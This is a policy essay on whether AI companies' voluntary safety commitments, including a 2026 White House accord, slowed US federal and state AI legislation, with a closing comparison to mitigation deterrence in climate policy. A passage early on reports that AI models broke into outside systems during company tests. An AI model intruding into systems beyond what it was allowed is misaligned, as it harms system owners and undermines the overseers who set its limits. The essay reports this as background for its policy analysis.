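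The frameworks made the mild version of the law possible. A law requiring companies to publish their safety rules and follow them is only worth passing if some companies have shown they can write such rules. Without that example, legislators would have had to write detailed standards, which Newsom was unlikely to accept so soon after his veto, or settle for reporting and whistleblower rules alone. California would then probably have ended 2025 with a weaker law or none. The frameworks could have displaced a stricter law only if one had a realistic chance of passing, and the strongest candidate had already failed.

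Christiano's prediction therefore holds up better than ControlAI's in California and New York, where the policies helped produce laws within about two years. It holds up less well in Washington, as Anthropic wrote in 2026 that discussions of AI safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". The state laws also still lack most of the outside oversight that Christiano considered necessary in 2023, when he explained why voluntary policies would not be enough.

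## The 2026 White House accord and the Senate bill blocked the same day

By September 2026, members of both parties in Congress wanted a law on AI safety. Over the summer, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models breaking into outside systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival.

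On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. The same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have given the government early access to new models. The Senate's negotiations had broken down before the signing, and both Trump and the House leadership had already made clear that they opposed new rules. This weakens the case for displacement suggested by the timing.

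### What the companies agreed to

The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for their companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from an order of the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order.

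The accord itself fills a single page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into other systems.
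2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee this work, receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices.

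The most substantial addition is the outside auditor, which neither the 2023 White House pledge nor California's SB 53 requires. But the auditor would check only whether a company's controls work as the company intends. Since each company designs its own controls, a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as planned.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also has no penalties. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, negotiated national security agreements with companies, and the law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the accord's signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that the word "will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings. He considers the accord less detailed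 than the 2023 pledge, and argues that it leaves companies with the same commercial reasons to spend their money on more powerful models.

Martin's reading is slightly too harsh, because the signers also state that their companies "are committed to doing this". But the accord set no deadline or minimum standard for the controls, so it would have been very hard to show that a company had broken its commitment.

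The accord ends by allowing for a law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies promised to carry out the steps whether or not a law required them. In 2023 they had said their commitments would last until regulation took over, which treated a law as the expected next stage, but in 2026 they treated it as one possibility. Critics of voluntary commitments would predict this change, though it may reflect the views of the president who signed the document more than those of the companies.

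The companies may also have signed to reduce their antitrust risk, a motive unrelated to avoiding a law. Earlier that month, Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust rules so competing developers could work together on safety. Martin thinks the president's signature on a promise to meet regularly could plausibly signal that federal antitrust officials would not object.

### Who used the accord as a reason to hold back

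Trump had rejected the case for AI regulation two weeks before the signing. In a post on 14 September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever before called for rules that could bankrupt them (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

After meeting the executives at the White House, Trump was willing to discuss safety as long as the companies were in charge of it. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Basu writes that Trump compared the accord to a constitution and presented it as proof that a divided industry could still govern itself. His adviser David Sacks treated the companies' acceptance of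 responsibility as a success in itself, while Amodei thought the accord was only a start.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, linked the accord to legislation most directly. As Speaker, he largely controlled which bills reached a vote. Outside the White House, he pushed back on calls for regulation and said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel". He promised further deliberation but no bill. He praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its internal controls and layers of review, but didn't describe what a law might contain.

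Few officials in the other cases had both the power to stop a law and a voluntary commitment to cite, and fewer still cited it as openly as Johnson did. But Johnson, like Trump, had made up his mind before the accord, which gave him a better answer to reporters' questions. On 13 September he told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Two days later, Solender reported that Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before it left for a six-week recess, which would last until after the November election.

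### The Senate talks and Warner's bill

A law had seemed more likely in the Senate. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who had worked together on a licensing framework in 2023, were pressing for a vote on a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

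The main negotiations were between Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. About a day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had raised her concerns publicly, though Gold still thought the bill was the most likely route to a law that year.

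The Senate talks had stalled by the early morning of 29 September, hours before the White House released the accord. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar both expected no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the parties had not agreed on a bill. The committee would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

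The dispute over the bill's reach was public by 11 September, and Cruz blamed the delay on the lack of agreement between the parties. This is evidence against the possibility that senators pushed less hard for the bill because they expected a White House announcement, though it doesn't rule it out.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get around the deadlock on 29 September by asking for unanimous consent to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. He had been working on AI legislation well before the accord, and in July had published a package of proposals (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). According to Belmore's *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (2026), he had planned to ask the Senate to pass a safety-testing bill on 24 September.

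| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies | The AI Safety Board |
| Outside scrutiny | An independent auditor or evaluator | Government access to models at least 45 days before release |
| Safety incidents | A board committee makes sure the company fixes them | Report within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
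| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards and security controls |

Cruz blocked the bill by objecting. A request for unanimous consent fails if any senator opposes it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Senators normally use the procedure for uncontroversial business, so it was very unlikely to produce a major new regulator. The request did force an opponent of the bill to explain himself in public, which opponents of a licensing law in 2023 had rarely had to do.

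Cruz said Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He argued that a federal law also had to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, and he described AI development as a race with China. He also said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". That complaint had some merit, since the bill did not yet have a number and the Senate would have passed it without a recorded vote.

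The reasons Roll Call reports for blocking the bill do not include the companies' promise to police themselves. Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. The White House did not release the text of the accord until later that day, although Cruz could have heard what it would contain.

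Cruz's actions the next day also suggest that the accord did not prompt his objection. He blocked a bill that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had long disagreed with him about AI regulation. The accord's four layers of control do not cover deepfakes.

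The senators who did discuss self-regulation in the floor debate used it to argue for a law. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Basu notes that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI is a partial counterexample. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it would delay its share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety.

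Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, saw more use in voluntary rules. He told reporters that the government should start by bringing the industry together to work out which "self-imposed regs" it could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification. He seems to have meant this as groundwork for legislators, including state legislators, rather than as a replacement for them. Of the senators Roll Call quoted, he came closest to the White House's position.

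### From the signing to December

On 1 October Warner said he would keep pushing his bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the election. The administration had meanwhile begun to build on the accord. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the new group, led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

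The accord gained deadlines in December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the six companies would form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These dates address part of Martin's criticism. From January, outsiders should be able to ask whether a company has an auditor and expect a yes or no. Minimum standards, if demanding enough, could also let auditors measure a company against more than its own intentions. A company that misses the deadlines would still break no law, but it might have a harder time explaining the failure to the president than a company that neglected the 2023 pledge did.

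By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 3 November elections, and they will take over from the Republicans in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though any bill would still need Trump's signature.

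*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before members of Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. She and the California Republican Jay Obernolte had been promoting an earlier version before the accord.
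- The MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

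Nearly all the leading American developers had signed the accord, and Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced demand for a law most when participation was this broad. The accord does not seem to have reduced demand among legislators who were already campaigning for a law. Warner carried on, and two months later the main proposals included powers to stop a release, which went well beyond anything the companies had accepted. The accord could still have reassured voters or less committed members of Congress, whose views cannot be inferred from these proposals.

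### Whether the accord slowed legislation

No bill had a realistic chance of becoming law before the November election. The bill Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating came closest, but they had not agreed on its contents. Warner's bill was more complete but had almost no chance under the procedure he used. Even if the Senate had passed either bill, the House would not have taken it up before the recess, and Trump had shown no willingness to sign it.

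Officials in the White House and the House leadership used the accord to defend their decision not to regulate, but they probably would have made the same decision without it. Johnson and Trump had stated their positions about two weeks earlier, and both gave reasons, such as harm to American innovation, that did not depend on the companies' promises.

The speed with which Trump changed his tone is a better argument for displacement. He signed a document about AI dangers fifteen days after calling them a hoax and five weeks before an election, which suggests that he felt some need to respond. Solender points out that the two parties now work together most often during crises, and such moments can pass quickly. If the accord reduced the pressure on Republican leaders at the one time when they might have given way, it could have displaced a law without changing anyone's opinion.

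That would require signs that the leaders were close to giving way, and there are few. Johnson had been willing to send the House home for six weeks while the employees' warnings were still in the news. Pressure for a law did not fade afterwards, as the proposals of late 2026 show.

The accord probably had no effect on what happened in the Senate on 29 September. The talks had already stalled, and Cruz objected to the bill's design, its treatment of state laws and the way Warner had brought it forward. Whether the accord affected the lame duck session is less clear. Cruz had said the committee might take up a bill then, and Schatz wanted Congress to concentrate on the subject, but as of 4 December none of the three main proposals was law. Republican senators who thought the new auditors deserved a trial might have been content to wait, but their party was also about to lose its majority and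 had little time to resolve the dispute left over from September.

Congress has not codified the accord or, so far, used it as the outline for a federal law. The accord's main idea is that companies should check themselves and pay someone independent to check them again. The three proposals instead rely on a public regulator that can stop a release. That approach draws more on earlier bills, such as Warner's plan for a board in the Commerce Department and the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation programme, than on anything the companies signed.

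This could change in 2027, because Congress will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. In California and New York, governors who could veto a strict bill ended up with laws close to what companies were already doing. Trump will be in a similar position, and the four layers of control are the only AI safety requirements he has signed. Democrats who want a law he will sign may have to start from them. If they send him a stricter bill, he will be able to cite the safety teams and auditors that should be in place by then, which would make the accord a more serious obstacle to legislation than it was when he signed it.

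## Other explanations for the absence of a US federal AI law

Congress passed no frontier AI safety law under Joe Biden, who had asked for legislation, or in the first 22 months of Donald Trump's second term. Voluntary commitments are one possible reason, but several others could have prevented a law even if companies had made no commitments. The case for displacement therefore depends on how well those other reasons explain the absence of a law.

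### A Congress that rarely regulates technology

By October 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, about half of them meant to reduce harms, according to a count cited in Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Any that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January.

Congress often fails to pass technology bills. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes Congress as long reluctant to regulate the industry, and cites a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety that has repeatedly stalled. The Senate passed a version of that bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Since a child safety bill with that much support failed, the failure of a frontier AI bill does not need a special explanation such as voluntary commitments.

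Congress does sometimes act. In 2024 it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and in 2025 it made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. But the first law targeted a foreign company on national security grounds, and the second was narrow and had Trump's support. A law that lets officials test or block the products of America's most valuable companies is much harder to pass. Displacement may also explain part of Congress's poor record, since self-regulation may have delayed some of the earlier laws, as it probably did with online privacy.

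Congressional procedure partly explains the absence of a federal AI law. A major bill normally has to get through a committee, win 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, reach a vote in the House, which the Speaker can refuse to hold, and get the president's signature. If a bill had an independent 60% chance at each of these four stages, it would become law about 13% of the time. The stages are not independent, because a popular bill does better at all of them, but one determined opponent in the right position can stop a bill.

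Large bipartisan laws now mostly follow crises, as Solender points out. After the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, Congress passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure bill, a $280 billion bill for semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press. On this view, an AI law will come after a serious enough accident, whatever the companies have promised. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 increased the pressure for a law but came shortly before the midterm elections. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Republican senator John Kennedy as saying an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame duck session too.

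### The change of president and the race with China

Trump's return to office explains much of why the US had no federal AI law in 2025 and 2026, but not why Congress passed none in 2023 and 2024. Biden would very probably have signed an AI safety law. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI and wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

Disagreement between the parties does not fully explain the absence of a federal AI law. Democrats generally want stricter rules than Republicans, but Touchberry (2026) notes in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that lawmakers also disagree within their own parties. Among Republicans, Hawley wants the government to test frontier models before release, while House Speaker Johnson opposes new restrictions.

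Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 will partly test this explanation. If a strict law passes while the companies' commitments are still in place, party control was probably a bigger obstacle than the commitments. Another failure to pass one would be harder to interpret, because Trump could still veto a bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes that constraint and hopes it will produce a light-touch law.

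Competition with China gives opponents a reason to resist regulation under any president. Johnson said on 15 September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would cost America its "edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The day before, Trump had written that China's president would not stand in the way of AI.

The argument about China is strong against a pause that would bind only American companies, but much weaker against a duty to test models or publish safety plans, which would slow development far less. Ted Cruz nevertheless brought up China when he blocked Warner's bill, which required only the milder kind of duty. A politician who cites China, like one who cites voluntary commitments, may have decided against a law for other reasons. If fear of China is the real obstacle, support for American rules should grow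 when China accepts similar ones, and should not depend much on whether American companies keep their promises.

### Agreement on the danger but not on the law

Members of Congress who wanted a law in September 2026 had very different ones in mind:

- Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models.
- Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks, with the Commerce Department in charge.
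- Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order shutdowns.
- Kennedy also wanted a kill switch, but one that companies controlled.

All but Kennedy's had sponsors from both parties, but Roll Call thought none had the critical mass of support it needed to advance.

The Senate leadership's negotiations ran into the same problem. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering whether to require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could have challenged the decision in court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety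 tests.

Uncertainty about what to regulate helps explain why the Senate talks stalled, but it explains a delay better than years of failure to pass a law. Legislators often start with incompatible designs and compromise when they badly want a law. European negotiators settled equally difficult questions about the AI Act in December 2023, with elections approaching.

Voluntary commitments can reduce this uncertainty. California and New York wrote laws around frameworks that companies had already published, and the Obernolte–Trahan bill used the same basic approach. But opponents can also use the commitments to argue for waiting until companies and officials learn which safeguards work.

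### The dispute over state laws

The main obstacle dividing even supporters of a federal safety law is preemption, where a federal law or order overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, with some exceptions. Republicans did not need Democratic votes in the Senate because this kind of budget bill requires only a simple majority. But such bills can contain only budget measures, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money.

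Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Ted Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, on a five-year version that protected some state laws, including ones on child safety. She soon withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. The moratorium contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

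Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and asked presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

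The order did not repeal any state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later. A president can sue states or attach conditions to some federal money, but generally cannot remove a state law without Congress or the courts. EPIC, a privacy group, makes this argument and has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

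In 2026, supporters of preemption began offering safety rules in exchange for it. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

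The Senate draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed in September would also have overridden state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. By December, the three main proposals in Congress, including a revised bill from Trahan, all left stronger state laws in place.

Disagreement over whether a federal safety law should override state laws can block a law that most senators want. Suppose 45 senators will vote for a safety law only if it overrides state laws, 45 will vote for one only if it does not, and 10 oppose any law. Ninety senators want a safety law, but each version gets only 45 votes, 15 short of the 60 it needs.

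Compromise is difficult because many people on both sides can accept having no federal law. Without one, supporters of strict rules keep the laws in California and New York, which a weak federal law might suspend without adequately replacing them. Companies that want uniform rules have little reason to accept new federal duties if they must still comply with every state's laws. As more states legislate, companies would gain more from preemption and supporters of state laws would lose more.

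The real Senate is less neatly divided, and a strong enough federal standard might win over Democrats such as Cantwell. But the dispute over whether to override state laws explains well why the bipartisan bills of 2026 failed to attract support. If it is the main obstacle, a bill that leaves state laws alone should gain Democratic votes and lose Republican ones. The dispute explains much less about 2023, when states had hardly any frontier AI laws to override.

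### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Larger technology companies already had big lobbying operations. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, close to their usual amounts, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

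These totals do not show how much of the money was spent opposing regulation. American lobbying reports list the bills and subjects a company discussed with officials, but not which side it took. Some of the companies wanted more oversight, and much of the lobbying may have concerned data centres, chips or government contracts.

Campaign donations are easier to interpret. Leading the Future, the network of political funds backed by OpenAI's president and investors, launched in August 2025. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the network aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. A rival network, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit,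 on the condition that the non-profit not spend the money on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, about 42%, supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts total donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million and describes them as an effort to dominate the policy debate. That description treats the industry as one bloc, although some of its members paid to defeat candidates whom others supported.

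The companies' public requests for regulation were often compatible with opposing particular laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for greater government oversight in September 2026, while the company's president was funding Leading the Future, a campaign against state rules. The campaign says it wants a single national framework, so both men could favour federal regulation, provided it was mild and overrode the states. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to shield companies from some state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. This is unusually direct evidence of a company offering voluntary cooperation in place of binding regulation, although it was seeking to avoid state laws rather than a federal one.

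Anthropic's spending matched its public position more closely. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium and the company backed SB 53. But in 2024 it had pushed California to weaken SB 1047.

The AI industry's political spending has a mixed record. The industry's allies lost the moratorium vote 99 to 1. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI political funds lost in November 2026, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency funds spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. Still, stopping a bill takes much less influence than passing one, and fear of a well-funded opponent may keep a legislator quiet long before an election. Lobbying probably made a strict law less likely, but the new AI campaign funds appeared too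 late to explain the failures of 2023 and 2024.

### September 2026 as a test

In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI publicly asked for more government oversight of AI, according to ABC News, but the politicians who could enact it resisted. Trump led the opposition, Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and Johnson largely deferred to the White House. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see a solution ready for a vote.

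These requests did not make a law much easier to pass, at least before the election, which suggests that the industry's public opposition had not been the main obstacle. The companies may have expected this, since the president had promised to resist regulation and asking for it therefore carried little risk. Supporting a specific bill with real penalties would have been better evidence that they wanted regulation. Whatever the companies wanted, Trump and Johnson could stop a bill themselves, so their opposition best explains why no law passed that month.

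Johnson did use self-regulation as an argument. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on 15 September, adding that companies that wanted to slow down should do so. He spoke two weeks before the White House accord, and Roll Call does not report him citing any earlier pledge or evidence that companies had kept one. His argument relied on companies being free to regulate themselves, so he could have made it even if none had ever signed a pledge.

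### How much these explanations leave for displacement

Some of these explanations compete directly with displacement. The 60-vote rule, the president's veto and the dispute over state laws would all have obstructed a federal law even if companies had made no promises. Fear of China is also mostly a competing explanation, because an official who thinks rules would help China has a reason to oppose them even when companies behave badly.

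Lobbyists can use the voluntary commitments to argue against legislation. For example, a lobbyist might tell a senator that companies already test their models under a voluntary commitment. If that argument helps stop a law, both the lobbying and the commitment may be causes. Lawmakers who are reluctant to regulate can also cite the commitments to deflect public pressure. Better evidence about private meetings could therefore support both lobbying and displacement as explanations.

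The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose a federal safety law had a 10% chance of passing without voluntary commitments, and the commitments cut that to 5%:

| | Without commitments | With commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a law passes | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that no law passes | 90% | 95% |

The commitments halved the chance of a law, from 10% to 5%, which would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks the law could prevent a catastrophe. But they raised the chance of no law only from 90% to 95%. If the commitments never help a law to pass, then in any one case where no law passes, the chance that one would have passed without them is 5 in 95, or about 5%.

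Critics and defenders of the commitments can both be partly right about Congress. Congress would probably have passed no AI law without the commitments, but they may have substantially reduced the small chance that it would.

The result changes when a law is more likely to pass in the first place. If commitments cut its chance of passing from 60% to 30%, its chance of failing rises from 40% to 70%, and the commitments account for 30 of those 70 points, or about 43%. Commitments are therefore more likely to have prevented a law where a government had the votes and a plan to legislate, as Britain's did in 2024, than in Congress, where a bill can be stopped in so many other ways.

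## How far the comparison with mitigation deterrence in climate policy holds

Mitigation deterrence occurs when the prospect of another climate measure weakens emission cuts. Climate researchers looking for it have long been unable to observe what governments would have done without an easier option, and the same problem makes displacement hard to prove in AI policy. No author appears to have applied the theory directly to AI companies' safety commitments, but critics of those commitments have a similar worry, that a promise can weaken action now even if nobody keeps it.

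### How a promise can weaken emission cuts

*Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies* (Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield, 2018) examines proposals to remove greenhouse gases from the air. One is to grow plants, burn them for energy and store the carbon dioxide underground. Many of the computer models behind international climate targets assume large amounts of removal later this century, so they can meet the targets with slower emissions cuts today. Markusson and colleagues think this has helped to sustain weak agreements, because governments could sign up to a target without accepting abrupt changes to their energy systems.

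One account holds that mitigation deterrence is most harmful when officials overestimate how well carbon removal can replace emission cuts. The harm also depends on what else the cuts would have achieved. For example, closing a coal plant makes the local air cleaner, while removing the same amount of carbon dioxide somewhere else does not.

Better information for officials may not solve the problem, because some companies benefit from the promise of carbon removal. It protects the value of their oil and gas investments by making it seem safe to keep using them. Building the equipment would be expensive, so the promise may be worth more to these companies than the technology. An AI company that promises a costly safeguard is in a similar position, since the promise provides some reassurance immediately but the company pays for the safeguard only when it delivers it.

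A worst-case calculation published in 2020 estimated how much extra carbon could reach the atmosphere by 2100 in three ways:

1. **Substitution and failure.** Governments plan for removal in place of emission cuts, and the removal never happens. The calculation assumed that 70% of the expected removal would replace cuts, which puts 50 to 229 billion tonnes of carbon at risk.
2. **Rebounds.** Removal projects cause new emissions, for example when companies use captured carbon dioxide to force more oil out of old wells. This could add 25 to 134 billion tonnes.
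3. **Imagined offsets.** People skip cuts because they expect removal to make up for them, without any formal plan. If volunteers plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes, the volunteers, the landowner and a buyer of carbon credits might each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes. This could add 182 to 297 billion tonnes.

The combined total is 371 to 545 billion tonnes. This range is narrower than adding the three separate ranges would give, because the more removal governments formally plan, the fewer expensive cuts remain to skip. The lower total therefore adds the low figures for the first two effects to the high figure for the third, and the higher total does the reverse.

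This would add 0.6 to 0.9°C of warming at a middle estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon. At a high estimate, it could add up to 1.4°C, nearly doubling the warming under policies that aim to limit it to 1.5°C.

These figures depend on severe assumptions. The estimate for the first effect assumes that removal fails completely, while the estimate for the second assumes that companies build at least some of it. The third counts all remaining cuts that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide as vulnerable. The calculation also leaves out helpful effects, such as people working harder to cut emissions because the target seems achievable. It estimates how much damage deterrence could do, but does not measure whether any government cut emissions less because of a promise.

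### Solar geoengineering and insurance

Most of the experiments concern solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. The best-known proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spray tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. This might work quickly and cheaply, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep making the oceans more acidic. If governments sprayed the particles for a long time and then stopped, temperatures would rise rapidly.

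Researchers often describe the fear that geoengineering would weaken emission cuts as "moral hazard", a term from insurance. People who are protected from the consequences of a risk have less reason to guard against it. Markusson and colleagues cite Lin's example of flood insurance, which may encourage building on flood plains. Lin (2013) thought it premature to dismiss this concern about geoengineering.

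*Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* accepts that mitigation deterrence is real but calls "moral hazard", a term from insurance, a misnomer. A home insurer has a contractual duty to pay after a flood, and it can charge more for a risky house or insist on precautions. Nobody owes the world a working geoengineering programme, and those who delay cutting emissions may not be the ones who suffer if it fails. Voluntary AI commitments differ from insurance in much the same way, because they give the public no right to compensation if a model causes harm.

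Supporters of solar geoengineering nearly always say that it should not replace or delay emission cuts. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, points out that some of them use economic models in which the cheapest way to limit climate damage involves a delay. A slower transition costs less, partly because fewer power plants have to close early, so emissions fall more slowly in these models when solar geoengineering is available. A supporter can accept this result and still oppose abandoning the cuts altogether. Clark objects that the delay would benefit people alive now and leave later generations dependent on the technology.

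The debate on AI commitments has the same ambiguity. Almost everyone in government who praised the commitments in 2023 said that they were no substitute for legislation. An official can sincerely believe that and still treat them as a reason to delay legislation, as British ministers did in February 2024.

### What people do when they hear about an alternative

*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, 2016) tested for mitigation deterrence with real money. In an online experiment, 658 people in Germany each received €10, which they could keep or spend on carbon offsets, each costing €1 and paying for a 50 kg reduction in carbon dioxide. People who read only basic information about climate change bought an average of 4 offsets, while those who also read about aerosol injection bought 4.59.

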